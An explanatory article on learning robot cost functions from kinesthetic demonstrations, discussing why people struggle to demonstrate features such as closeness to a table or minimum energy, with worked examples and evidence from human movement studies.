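# Why people struggle to demonstrate unintuitive cost features, such as energy use or features learned by neural networks

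## What is a cost feature, and how is a cost learned from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstration is a way to program a robot by showing it a task. A person performs the task, often by moving the robot's arm through it, and an algorithm infers from the recorded movement what the person was trying to achieve. The algorithm produces a cost function, a formula that scores any way of doing the task, with lower scores for better ones. The robot can then search for low-scoring movements, including in situations the person never demonstrated.

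Learning a cost from demonstrations depends on people being able to show what its features measure. This is easy for some features. For example, most people can steer a cup around a laptop instead of over it. A feature is unintuitive when a person cannot readily picture, perceive or produce its best value. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) named two extreme examples, the total energy of a system and features learned by complex function approximators such as neural networks. They tested a milder case, the distance between a robot's hand and a table.

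### Trajectories, features and weights

In their set-up, which serves as a running example, a robot arm with seven joints has to carry a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard to a spot just above a table, past a laptop. The arm's state at any moment is roughly the angles of its joints, and the sequence of states from start to finish is a trajectory, written ξ. Many trajectories complete the task. Some go straight over the laptop, some swing around it, and some stay high until the last moment.

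A feature is one measurable quantity that enters the cost. Bobu and colleagues used three:

- Efficiency: the squared speed of the movement, added up over all time steps.
- Table: the distance to the table, added up over all time steps.
- Laptop: a penalty that is zero outside a sphere around the laptop and grows as the arm moves further inside it, again added up over all time steps.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), which used similar cup-carrying tasks, gives a practical reason for the table feature, which is that a cup carried too high might break if it slipped. The feature is added up over every time step, so a cup that stays high for most of the trip gets a bad table score even if it comes down to the right place at the end.

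The cost combines the three totals:

$$C(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \theta_3 \Phi_3(\xi)$$

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals for the trajectory ξ, and θ is the list of weights, one per feature, that set how much each feature counts. Only the table matters when θ = (0, 1, 0), and only the laptop matters when θ = (0, 0, 1), so in the second case a slow, high, roundabout path has zero cost if it stays clear of the laptop. Much of the literature uses a reward function instead, which is the cost function with its sign reversed.

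The cost is linear in its features because it is a weighted sum of them, but each feature can be arbitrarily complicated. An engineer can write a feature by hand, as here, or train a neural network to compute it. Six years after the earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still used a linear reward, for a robot that has to carry a coffee cup past a laptop.

No choice of θ can make up for a feature missing from Φ. If the person wants the cup kept away from their own body and the list contains only efficiency, table and laptop, the learner cannot represent that wish. This is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's assumptions and the truth, which was the main subject of the 2020 paper. It is also common, because features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about" (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).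 An unintuitive feature causes a different problem, in which the demonstrations are wrong even though the feature is in the list and the person may even know it is there.

### From a movement to a belief about the weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the cup example, the features are fixed, a person moves the arm, and the algorithm has to find θ from that movement.

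Copying the movement would be simpler than learning a cost. But Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a copy captures which actions go with which situations but not why, so it works only in situations like those in the demonstrations. If somebody moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the copied movement detours around the place where the laptop used to be. A cost with a laptop feature still works, because the feature measures the distance to wherever the laptop is.

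*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes learning a cost from demonstrations as ill-posed, since several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, θ = 0, all trajectories have the same cost, so all are optimal. One demonstration of a cup going around a laptop might mean that the person wants to protect the laptop. It might equally mean that they like curved paths, an alternative the 2022 paper raises.

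Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by keeping a probability for every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. That requires a rule for how likely a person with given weights is to produce a given trajectory. A rule that assumes perfect people is useless in practice, because one wobble of the hand would rule out the true weights. The usual choice is the noisily rational model:

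$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)\right)$$

The left side is the probability that a person whose weights are θ produces the trajectory ξ. The product θ · Φ(ξ) is the cost from before. The minus sign makes costlier trajectories less probable, and the exponential makes the probability fall by a constant factor for each extra unit of cost. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right side by its sum over all possible trajectories gives the actual probabilities. The confidence parameter β, which is zero or greater, sets how closely people follow the cost in this model.

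The exponential form goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which derived a probabilistic model of demonstrations from the principle of maximum entropy. This principle roughly means assuming as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called a later variant the most popular formulation in the field.

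The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ from a demonstration. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate θ, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that θ would have produced the observed trajectory, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts probability toward the candidates that better explain the demonstration. The updated belief becomes the prior for the next demonstration.

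An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of β. Suppose only two trajectories exist. Going over the laptop has an efficiency total of 1 and a laptop total of 3, going around it has an efficiency total of 2 and a laptop total of 0, and the table totals are equal. Suppose also that the learner considers two candidates, a person who wants only efficiency and one who wants only to keep the laptop safe, and gives each a probability of one half. The demonstrator then goes around the laptop.

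| β | Chance that an efficiency-only person goes around | Chance that a laptop-only person goes around | Belief in "laptop only" after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| 1 | 27% | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.005% | almost 100% | over 99.99% |

With a small β, the learner treats the movement as mostly accidental and hardly changes its belief about the weights. At β = 0, it models a person who moves at random, so no demonstration changes its belief. With a large β, it treats the movement as deliberate, and one demonstration nearly determines its belief. As β approaches infinity, it models a perfect optimiser. A large β speeds up learning if the demonstration is good, but if the person wanted to protect the laptop and botched the detour, it pushes the belief just as hard towards the wrong weights.

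The value of β is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, because doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues allowed only weight vectors θ of length one so that they could compare values of β across candidates.

A real robot arm has far more than two possible trajectories, too many to sum over exactly. Bobu and colleagues instead summed over 1,500 sampled trajectories, each produced by an optimiser for a randomly drawn θ, and restricted θ and β to a finite grid of values. They conceded that the sampling has no theoretical justification but reported that it works well in practice.

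For any β above zero, this model makes the lowest-cost trajectory the most probable, and errors become rarer as their cost rises. β can therefore account for people who are clumsy. But the model can only represent people who consistently aim at something other than the minimum as clumsy too, which matters a great deal for unintuitive features.

### How the person moves the arm

In the cup example, the person demonstrates through kinesthetic teaching, taking hold of the robot's arm and guiding it through the task. The main alternative is remote control, which has its own difficulties. *How Should We Teach Robots* (2026) points out that a joystick user has to break the intended motion into separate commands for moving and turning.

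Robot arms are heavy, so kinesthetic teaching normally relies on gravity compensation, in which the motors carry the arm's weight while the person guides it. In a typical example, *DexDirect* (2026), a system for collecting demonstrations, is first calibrated by estimating the direction of gravity, the load's mass and centre of mass, and the friction in the joints. It then uses a model of the arm to compute the torque each joint needs to hold up the arm and its load. The controller sends those torques to the motors and does not pull the arm towards any preset pose, so if the calibration is good, the arm stays roughly where it is when the person lets go. Sensors in the joints record the trajectory directly.

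Gravity compensation removes the weight of the robot arm but not its inertia. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (Tuma, Monetti and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the person still does all the work of starting and steering the motion, which gets exhausting over a long session.

### Three ways to miss the minimum

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on other kinds of feedback, Bıyık (2022) writes that the "fundamental assumption" of inverse reinforcement learning is that people can give near-optimal demonstrations, and adds that they rarely can. A person judges a demonstration by their own sense of a job well done, while the learner scores it with θ · Φ(ξ). The inference works only if a demonstration the person considers good is also near-optimal for the learner, meaning that it comes close to minimizing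 θ · Φ(ξ) under the weights the person holds. This can fail for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

A person may not know which motion minimizes the feature. The table feature is a mild example. Its total is lowest when the hand drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lower it gradually. They can see the table and could easily push the arm down early, but they have a different idea of what "close to the table" means. When a neural network computes the feature, a person may have no idea which motion would minimize it.

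Sometimes a person knows what to aim for but cannot perceive how well they are doing. One example is judging how freely a robot arm can move in a given pose. Near certain poses, called singularities, the arm loses the ability to move its hand in some direction, and the joint speeds needed to follow the hand's path can grow towards infinity. Engineers measure the margin from a singularity with the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speeds. This value describes how easily the hand moves in its most restricted direction. A person who pulls the hand in a straight line may drag the arm through a singularity that a longer, curved path would have avoided. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Dynamic Force Guidance Framework for Performance-Optimized Kinesthetic Teaching* that users typically cannot perceive how this margin varies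 from place to place. They cite earlier work for this claim and use it to motivate their design, so it is closer to informed engineering opinion than to a measurement. The claim is plausible because the margin depends on all the joint angles at once in a complicated way.

The last possibility is that the person knows the target and can tell how close they are, but cannot carry out the movement. If the efficiency feature uses joint speeds, then for an unobstructed trip of fixed duration it is lowest when every joint turns at its own constant rate from start to finish. Somebody who knew this would still have to steer seven joints with two hands. Tuma and colleagues note that an arm with spare joints is harder to guide, because the person has to manage the rest of the arm as well as the tool at its end. In their study with 16 participants, a controller that actively supported the person's movements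 significantly reduced physical effort and made agile tasks easier, which suggests that the ordinary mode had hindered people. The study concerns how an arm handles, so applying it to learned weights is an inference. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, likewise describes kinesthetic teaching as physically demanding and says that it requires skilled demonstrators, who are often scarce.

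It is impossible to tell from the recorded trajectory which of these happened, or whether anything went wrong. Merker and colleagues formalize the problem by giving each feature its own confidence parameter, βᵢ, so that the model can represent a person who follows one feature closely and another hardly at all. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on βᵢ and the weight θᵢ only through their product. If the cup passes the laptop at a different distance every time, the product for the laptop feature is close to zero. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been unable to show it, and we cannot determine which from the demonstrations alone.

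## What happened when people demonstrated a feature they found unintuitive?

Researchers can remove part of this ambiguity by telling people which feature to show. Bobu and colleagues did this with 12 people and a seven-joint JACO arm. After practicing moving the arm in gravity compensation, each person used it to carry the cup from the shelf to the table while prioritizing a feature the researchers had named, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop. Because the researchers had picked the feature, they knew which weights the learner should find. They ran the inference only after collecting all the demonstrations, so participants did not know how their movements scored and could not adjust them.

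### What the learner had to choose between

The learner knew the three features from the running example, efficiency, table and laptop, in that order:

$$\Phi_1(\xi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{x^t-x^{t-1}}{\Delta t}\right)^2 \qquad \Phi_2(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert x^t-x_{\text{table}}\rVert \qquad \Phi_3(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\{0,\;L-\lVert x^t-x_{\text{laptop}}\rVert\}$$

Here xᵗ is the robot's state at time step t (for the last two features, the position of its hand), Δt is the length of a time step, and L is the radius of the sphere around the laptop. The laptop formula has a cut-off at the edge of the sphere, so all paths that stay outside it are equally good. The table formula has no cut-off, so every extra centimetre of height at every time step adds to the cost.

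Each of the three weights could be 0, 0.5 or 1. After scaling every combination to length one and dropping duplicates, Bobu and colleagues had 19 candidate weight vectors. They paired these with nine values of the confidence parameter β, from 0.01 to 100, and gave each of the 171 resulting pairs the same prior probability, about 0.6%. The learner then compared each demonstration with the 1,500 sampled trajectories. The researchers predicted that when the feature was in the list, the learner would assign high probability to the correct weights paired with a high β.

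As a check, they gave the learner a perfect table demonstration computed with a trajectory optimiser. The learner favoured (0, 1, 0), the weights of somebody who cares only about the table, and the highest available β. So the candidates and sampled trajectories were good enough to identify the table feature from one optimal demonstration.

### Avoiding the laptop

In the easy case, the researchers asked people not to spill coffee over the laptop. When the learner used each demonstration separately, 10 of the 12 led it to the correct weights, (0, 0, 1), with high confidence. In the example that Bobu and colleagues plot, the learner's belief peaks at β = 100. The other two participants brought the cup too close to the laptop.

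When the learner used all 12 demonstrations together, it still favoured the correct weights, but the most probable β fell to about 1 because a single β has to fit everyone's demonstrations. Suppose a careless path picks up 0.1 units of laptop cost. At β = 100, the model makes that path about 22,000 times less probable than a path with no laptop cost, but at β = 1, only about 1.1 times less probable. Two careless demonstrations are enough to make high values of β very improbable.

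Participants did well partly because of the cut-off in the formula. They only had to stay outside the sphere, not find the best distance from the laptop, and it did not matter how smoothly or quickly they moved. The laptop task therefore shows that they could handle the arm well enough to meet a loose requirement, but it is weaker evidence that they could have hit a precise target.

### Staying close to the table

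The table feature was the difficult one to demonstrate. Most participants lowered the hand gradually instead of dropping it immediately to minimize the feature's total value. Bobu and colleagues describe the gradual motion as smoother and more natural.

A cup that descends evenly can have ten times the table cost of one that descends early, even though both end up in the same place and neither ever rises. If the cup starts at height h and descends evenly, its average height over the trip is h/2. If it comes down during the first tenth of the trip and then stays just above the table, its average height is about h/20.

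For the demonstration that Bobu and colleagues plot, the learner's belief had no clear peak. Several candidates that put a lot of weight on the table feature were favoured. This is unsurprising under the noisily rational model, because a high β makes such a high-cost path extremely improbable for a person with weights (0, 1, 0). A lower β makes the path more probable, but then one demonstration does less to separate the candidates. Giving some weight to efficiency also makes the path more probable, since an even descent avoids the high speeds of a sudden drop.

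All 12 table demonstrations together gave a much better result, with a strong probability on (0, 1, 0) and a reasonably high β.

| Demonstration | Weights the learner favoured | Most probable β |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, one person | (0, 0, 1) | 100 |
| Laptop, all 12 people | (0, 0, 1) | about 1 |
| Table, computed by an optimiser | (0, 1, 0) | 100 |
| Table, one person | several table-heavy candidates | no clear peak |
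| Table, all 12 people | (0, 1, 0) | reasonably high |

Under Bayes' rule, many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence. If each demonstration is only 1.5 times as likely under the right weights as under some rival weights, 12 independent demonstrations favour the right weights by about 130 to 1. Bobu and colleagues say that multiple demonstrations help to overcome the noise in what people do.

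But noise was only part of the problem. Most participants missed the optimum by coming down too late, and collecting more demonstrations does not average out an error that people share. If gradual descents had fitted some rival weights 1.5 times better than (0, 1, 0), the same arithmetic would have led the learner to favor the rival by 130 to 1. The pooled result was correct because (0, 1, 0) was still the best of the 19 candidates, which were far apart. The nearest alternatives give another feature half as much weight as the table. A learner with a finer grid might have chosen a small but non-zero weight for efficiency.

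The pooled result may also depend on only a few of the 12 people. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) collected demonstrations from 12 people on the same type of arm, with instructions about the table, the laptop and the person's own body. (These may be the same recordings, but neither paper says so.) They found that when the standard model learns from many demonstrations at once, the ones with unusual feature totals dominate, because few of the sampled trajectories have similar totals. A few participants who happened to lower the cup early could therefore have had a large influence on the pooled table result. Bobu and colleagues do not break that result down by person, so this remains only a possibility.

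*LESS is More* repeated the inference with ten different random sets of sampled trajectories and found that the learner's confidence could change a lot from one set to another. In its plotted example for the table task, two sets of 100 trajectories led to the same most probable weights but quite different levels of certainty. On the laptop task, the standard model was significantly less consistent than the paper's proposed replacement with sets of up to 100 trajectories, and no different from it with 300 or 1,000. The inference from the single demonstration used 1,500 trajectories, so an unlucky sample is probably not the main reason for the flat belief about the table, though nobody has checked this by drawing a second set.

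Some single demonstrations did work. Bobu and colleagues introduce their method with a recorded human demonstration of the same table behaviour, and the learner identified (0, 1, 0) from it, with a lower peak and a lower β than for the optimiser's version. They report that 10 of 12 laptop demonstrations worked individually, but they give no such count for the table and say only that "most users" descended gradually. We therefore know that the learner can fail to identify the table feature from one person's demonstration, but not how often this happens.

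### The remark about energy and learned features

Bobu and colleagues discuss the table case under the heading "Feature engineering". They open by noting that some cost functions may be particularly challenging or unintuitive for people. They write that "two extreme examples of this could be" features learned by neural networks and total energy, then move on to the table in the next sentence.

The researchers tested neither energy use nor features learned by neural networks. They wrote all three features in the learner's list by hand as short formulas. The efficiency feature, a sum of squared speeds, looks a little like an energy, but it leaves out mass and gravity, and the researchers didn't ask people to minimize it in any of the four demonstration cases. The remark about these two examples has no citation and is worded as a suggestion ("could be").

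The table result gives the suggestion some support. If people miss the optimum for a distance they can see, it would be surprising if they did better with a quantity they cannot see. But the result doesn't show how much worse they would do, or that 12 demonstrations would be enough for the learner to succeed despite their errors. Its success with the table depended on the error being mild. A gradual descent still resembles the optimum, because it ends at the table and passes through low positions on the way. An attempt at minimum energy might not resemble the optimum in this way.

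Other parts of the design also limit the conclusions. All the demonstrations came from one kind of task, carrying a cup past a laptop, and Bobu and colleagues list the simple task and the small number of features among their limitations. They present the demonstrations as case studies, without statistical tests. The participants also knew which single feature to show, whereas a person teaching a robot at home would have to work out what they want and then show several preferences in one movement. The study therefore probably overestimates how well people teach robots in general, although it fairly tests whether they can show a feature when they try.

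### Were the people wrong, or was the formula?

Bobu and colleagues call the gradual descents suboptimal "with respect to the robot's model", but that model was arguably poor. The weights treated as correct, (0, 1, 0), describe someone who would accept any speed to get the cup slightly lower slightly sooner. The instruction to stay close to the table didn't rule out other preferences, and people carrying coffee may also have wanted a smooth motion. If so, their real weights were a mixture, and a belief spread over several candidates that put heavy weight on staying close to the table may have described them better than (0, 1, 0) did.

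*LESS is More* concedes much the same point. In a separate browser experiment, people chose between paths on a grid, and the paper notes that the criteria they were given might not be the only ones they cared about. The researchers designed a control trial to measure people's other preferences. They had no equivalent for the robot arm, where the paper says the true reward is unavailable. If that also holds for the table demonstrations in the main study, the researchers knew which feature they had named but not the participants' full weights.

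The best argument that the participants in *LESS is More* demonstrated the feature badly is that they knew why the mug should stay low, since the instruction mentioned that it could slip and break. A mug that comes down late spends longer at a height from which a fall would break it, so an early descent would serve that purpose better. But this argument does not fully justify the formula, which penalizes every centimetre of height even though a slip from just above the table is harmless. A cut-off height would match the stated purpose more closely.

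More recent evidence suggests that even the laptop feature can be hard to demonstrate under some formulas. Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a Franka arm in a similar task. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance, and others moved as far away as they could. The average distance score was almost the same as after a request that named no feature (0.380 against 0.378), but the standard deviation across participants more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.137. A larger distance always scored better, with no cut-off, so the people who kept a sensible working distance scored worse. Under the 2020 formula, both groups would have had a laptop cost of zero as long as they stayed outside the sphere.

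How well someone demonstrates "distance to the laptop" therefore depends on which formula an engineer chose for it. Bobu (2023) similarly argues in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that a robot's features should reflect what people care about, and points out that what counts as "close" differs between people and situations. Her dissertation includes the table case in a part about detecting mismatches between the robot's features and the person's.

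The formula seems more responsible than the participants for the difficulty of the table task. The same 12 people used the same arm for both tasks, so general clumsiness does not explain why the laptop was easy and the table hard. The tasks differed in their instructions and in the shape of their formulas. The learner could not have identified this cause, since Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong set of features from a wrong model of how people behave.

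The researchers could have separated the two explanations with a simple follow-up: showing participants the optimiser's trajectory and asking whether it was what they had meant. People who said yes but still descended gradually on a second attempt would be having trouble executing the motion. People who said no would be disagreeing with the formula, and more practice with the arm would not help them.

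## Why is minimum energy hard to demonstrate?

People and engineers can disagree about what "close to the table" means, but "minimum energy" is much more ambiguous. Bobu and colleagues mention "minimizing the total energy of a system" but give no formula for it. Engineers use at least three quantities that would fit the phrase, and which of two trajectories has the lower energy can depend on which quantity they use.

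### Which energy?

In mechanics, the total energy of a robot arm is its kinetic energy, which comes from its motion, plus its potential energy, which comes from its height:

$$E(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\dot q^{\top} M(q)\,\dot q + U(q)$$

Here q is the list of joint angles, q̇ is the list of joint speeds, M(q) is a matrix describing how the arm's mass is distributed in that pose, and U(q) is the potential energy. The formula gives the energy at one instant, so the robot has to add up E(t) over all the time steps to tell trajectories apart. The change in energy from start to finish would be useless as a feature, because for an arm that starts and ends at rest it depends only on the two end poses. For example, a half-kilogram cup lowered by 60 cm loses about 2.9 J of potential energy whichever path it takes.

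For the cup alone, this sum is very close to the table feature from the 2020 study. Thirty centimetres above the table, the cup has about 1.5 J of potential energy, while moving at 1 m/s gives it only 0.25 J of kinetic energy. Because height contributes most of the sum, the best trajectory again comes down early and stays low, and the participants who lowered the cup gradually would have missed this minimum too. But the table task still doesn't test how well people demonstrate minimum energy, because most of the moving weight is in the arm, which can be higher or lower for the same cup height.

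Mechanical work is the energy that the motors put into the joints or take out of them:

$$W = \sum_i \int_0^T \left|\tau_i\,\dot q_i\right|\,dt$$

Here τᵢ is the torque (turning force) at joint i, q̇ᵢ is that joint's speed, and T is the movement's duration. The absolute value makes braking count as much as driving. A joint that holds up a weight without turning has zero speed, so it does no work.

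An electric motor still uses power while it holds a weight, because the current heats its windings. The heat grows with the square of the current, and the torque is roughly proportional to the current, so a common stand-in for heat loss is the integral of squared torque:

$$H = \sum_i \int_0^T \tau_i^2\,dt$$

*An Overview on Principles for Energy Efficient Robot Locomotion* (2018) describes simulations of legged robots that minimized only positive work per distance travelled, so braking added nothing to the total. The best gait depended on speed. Two-legged robots did best by walking at low speeds and running at high ones, while four-legged robots did best by walking, then trotting, then galloping as speed increased. A demonstrator who knew the right motion for one speed could therefore use the wrong one at another.

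A simplified example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Suppose a robot turns at its base to swing a 2 kg load around at constant height while its shoulder joint holds the load up. The holding torque is the load's weight times its horizontal distance from the shoulder. The robot can keep the load far out and finish in 4 seconds, or keep it close in and take 5 seconds.

| | Load held out | Load tucked in |
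|---|---|---|
| Distance from the shoulder | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Holding torque | 9.8 N·m | 3.9 N·m |
| Duration | 4 s | 5 s |
| Squared torque added up over time | about 385 | about 77 |

The slower path has a fifth of the faster path's total squared torque, although neither path does any net work against gravity. The example includes only the torque needed to hold the load, not the arm's own weight, the other joints, or the effort of starting and stopping.

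Now suppose the load starts and ends at 0.5 m, so a robot that tucks it in has to fold its arm first and unfold it at the end. For an arm with two 30 cm links and the elbow above the load, folding takes about 4.6 J of lifting at the shoulder and another 4.6 J of braking at the elbow. The two cancel, leaving the load at the same height, but W adds their absolute values, which come to about 9 J, and unfolding adds the same again. Keeping the load out takes almost no work by comparison, since the shoulder never turns. The least-work trajectory therefore keeps the load out, while the trajectory with the least holding torque tucks it in, so a person told only to "use as little energy as possible" cannot satisfy both formulas.

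Human arms show the same divergence. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) computed how a two-joint model of the arm would reach for a vertical bar under each of eight candidate costs. From some starting postures, the model minimized absolute work by turning only the elbow or only the shoulder. It minimized squared torque mostly by exploiting gravity, which produced paths that looked nothing like real reaching.

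### What a person can feel through the arm

Even after an engineer has chosen a formula for energy, the person demonstrating gets very little information about how well they are doing. In the table task, they could see the gap between the hand and the table, but they can't see energy use. Energy also adds up over the whole movement, so using more at the start can reduce the total. For example, folding the load in takes time and work at first but reduces the holding torque for the rest of the trip. To know whether this saves energy overall, the person has to predict the rest of the trip and add up the energy for both options. A display could show a running total, as it does in some cars, but the arm itself doesn't have one.

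Gravity compensation removes another clue, because the hand feels almost no weight in either position of the example above. Even with it switched off, a person supporting the load at the gripper would feel the same full weight, about 20 N, at 0.5 m and at 0.2 m. The distance from the shoulder changes the torque at the joint, which the person's hand does not feel.

The arm's inertia and any remaining friction make gentle, steady motion easier, and such motion may well lower the mechanical work. But they give no indication of holding torque, the only difference between the two paths in the table.

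A seven-joint arm adds another difficulty. Placing the hand takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so a seventh joint usually lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still. Each elbow position distributes the arm's weight differently and so needs different holding torques. Two demonstrations can therefore move the cup along the same path at the same speed but use different amounts of energy. A person who steers the cup by the gripper may let the elbow drift, so that part of their energy score comes from a motion they didn't choose.

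People can feel their own effort, but it may mislead them about how much energy the robot uses. For example, someone facing the robot might pull a heavy load towards their chest to make it easier to control. This moves the load away from the robot's base, so the robot needs more torque to hold it.

Bobu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2020 models. For demonstrations, they assume that people care about the states the robot passes through and not about the actions needed to reach them. For a separate method that learns from pushes, they add a penalty on the person's own effort and assume that the person doesn't explicitly care about the robot's effort. These are modelling assumptions, not findings about people, but an energy feature would fit neither well. The robot could compute energy from the recorded joint angles if it had a good model of its own masses. It could not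 simply measure the energy at its motors, because during a demonstration the person supplies part of the force that the motors would have to supply later.

### People do save energy with their own bodies

A serious objection is that people also cannot see the energy their own bodies use, yet they are good at saving it. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) reviews nearly a century of evidence that people tend to choose walking speeds, step frequencies and step widths close to those that use the least energy. It also covers newer evidence that energy use can explain how people slow down for turns and whether they step over a hole or down into it.

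Habits like these could come from evolution or a lifetime of practice, and neither would help someone with an unfamiliar robot. *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can find a new minimum within one session. Participants walked on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s with a motorized brace on each knee. In one setting, the braces resisted more as the person took quicker steps, so the step frequency that used the least energy was lower than usual. The other setting did the reverse. Each person tried both settings, on separate days.

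For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, the participants on average did not adapt. At their usual rate of 1.8 steps per second, they took about 1,300 steps without finding a way to walk that used less energy. The researchers then spent 15 minutes leading them through a wide range of step frequencies, partly with a metronome. When the participants could choose freely again, they moved towards the frequency that used the least energy. They ended up 5.7% below their original frequency in one setting and 6.9% above it in the other, which cut their energy use by 8.1% and 4.0% respectively. If a metronome then moved them away from the new frequency, they returned to it within seconds after the metronome stopped, without searching again.

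So people can learn to save energy in a situation they have never encountered, even when the savings are small, but participants needed to experience the alternatives first. Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019), in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, likewise note that people on a treadmill do not usually find the lower-energy gait spontaneously. McAllister and colleagues report that people whose steps naturally vary more are more likely to find it without guidance.

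The evidence that people save energy is more mixed for arm movements, which are closer to what a demonstrator does. Berret and colleagues asked 20 people to look at a vertical bar, close their eyes and quickly touch it with a fingertip at any height they liked. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures. Letting people choose the height makes it easier to tell costs apart, because different costs predict different heights, while many predict nearly the same path to a fixed point.

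The researchers then searched for the weighted mix of the eight candidate costs whose optimal movements best matched each person's average paths. A robot learning from demonstrations makes the same kind of inference. On average, absolute work made up about 40% of the recovered cost and smoothness of the joint movements about 35%. This two-part mix clearly fit 15 of the 20 people. Two showed no sign of minimizing work, and their reaches varied the most from trial to trial.

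Neither joint smoothness nor work was enough to predict the movements alone. Joint smoothness predicted where people would touch the bar to within about 5 cm, compared with 11 cm for work, but it got the curvature of some paths wrong. Work predicted the right direction of curvature but exaggerated how much the paths curved. *The Inactivation Principle* (2008), an earlier paper by Berret and colleagues, found signs of the same economy in the timing and muscle activity of vertical pointing movements.

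These results come from a model of the arm, not from measurements of participants' energy use, and the method assumes that people's movements are optimal for some mix of the listed costs. A later study of reaching, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016), gave less support to energy. Predictions based on energy alone missed people's actual hand paths by 15.5 cm on average, compared with 6.2 cm for a purely kinematic cost, which depends only on the motion and not on the forces behind it. Combining the costs reduced the error to 5.5 cm, which was not significantly better than the kinematic cost alone.

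A demonstration that mixes energy with other preferences is a problem for a robot learning from it, even if energy is a large part of the mix. A person guiding a robot also moves their own arm and probably keeps their usual preference for smooth movement, which would fit the gradual descents at the table. If people did the same when asked to show minimum energy, their demonstrations would be a compromise between energy and smoothness. The robot might then attribute the whole motion to the energy feature, or to some other feature that happens to fit.

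People also depart from the energy minimum when something else matters more to them. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment that made people choose between walking in a crouch, which tires particular muscles, and walking up an incline, which uses more energy overall. People chose the incline. On a treadmill with two belts at different speeds, walkers gradually even out the lengths of their steps, but *Evidence of Energetic Optimization during Adaptation Differs* (2017) found that equal steps minimized a combination of metabolic cost and leg mechanics, not metabolic cost alone. So even in our own bodies, the "energy" we minimize may combine several signals.

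### Does the skill carry over to a machine?

The main reason to doubt that people can demonstrate minimum energy use on a robot is that the relevant sensors are in their own bodies and don't respond to the current in the robot's motors. According to McAllister and colleagues, receptors in muscles and tendons respond to length, speed and force within tens of milliseconds, and together they could give the brain a fast estimate of mechanical work. Receptors for oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood measure energy use more directly but lag by 10 to 20 seconds, which is longer than it takes to carry a cup to a table. Researchers don't yet know how the brain combines these signals.

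The knee-brace experiment offers some evidence on this point, because it attached people to a machine. Selinger and colleagues designed the braces to distinguish minimizing the motor's torque from minimizing the body's energy use. When a metronome held participants at a step frequency with low resistance and then stopped, they moved to one with higher resistance, because their bodies used less energy there overall. The motor was there to resist the participants rather than help them, so its torque doesn't measure the machine's energy use. Still, the participants could feel that torque directly on their legs and did not minimize it. A robot arm in gravity compensation gives a person even less reason to minimize its motors' torque.

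People who wear assistive exoskeletons also learn to use less energy as they move. McAllister and colleagues cite estimates that the wearer's adaptation accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the energy saved. This is good evidence that people can learn to work with an unfamiliar machine, but here too the energy they save is their own.

People also seem to save energy in their own movements without being aware of it. In research that McAllister and colleagues cite, participants who shifted to a gait that used less energy did not notice the change and could not describe their new preference. A demonstrator, by contrast, has to produce a low-energy movement on request, for a device whose energy use they have never felt. A short practice period, like the one in the 2020 study, lets people get used to how an arm handles but gives them no experience of which movements use little energy.

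People do have some useful intuitions about energy. They have learned that a heavy bag is more tiring to hold at arm's length, so many would probably tuck in the 2 kg load without being told. McAllister and colleagues also mention that people can tell from pictures alone which stair height takes the least energy to climb, which shows that experience can help people judge energy by sight. These intuitions should help most when a robot resembles a human body. They would mislead people about a robot with brakes that can hold its arm out using almost no energy, and they are little help in deciding where to put the elbow of a seven-joint arm or whether an energy saving is worth an extra second.

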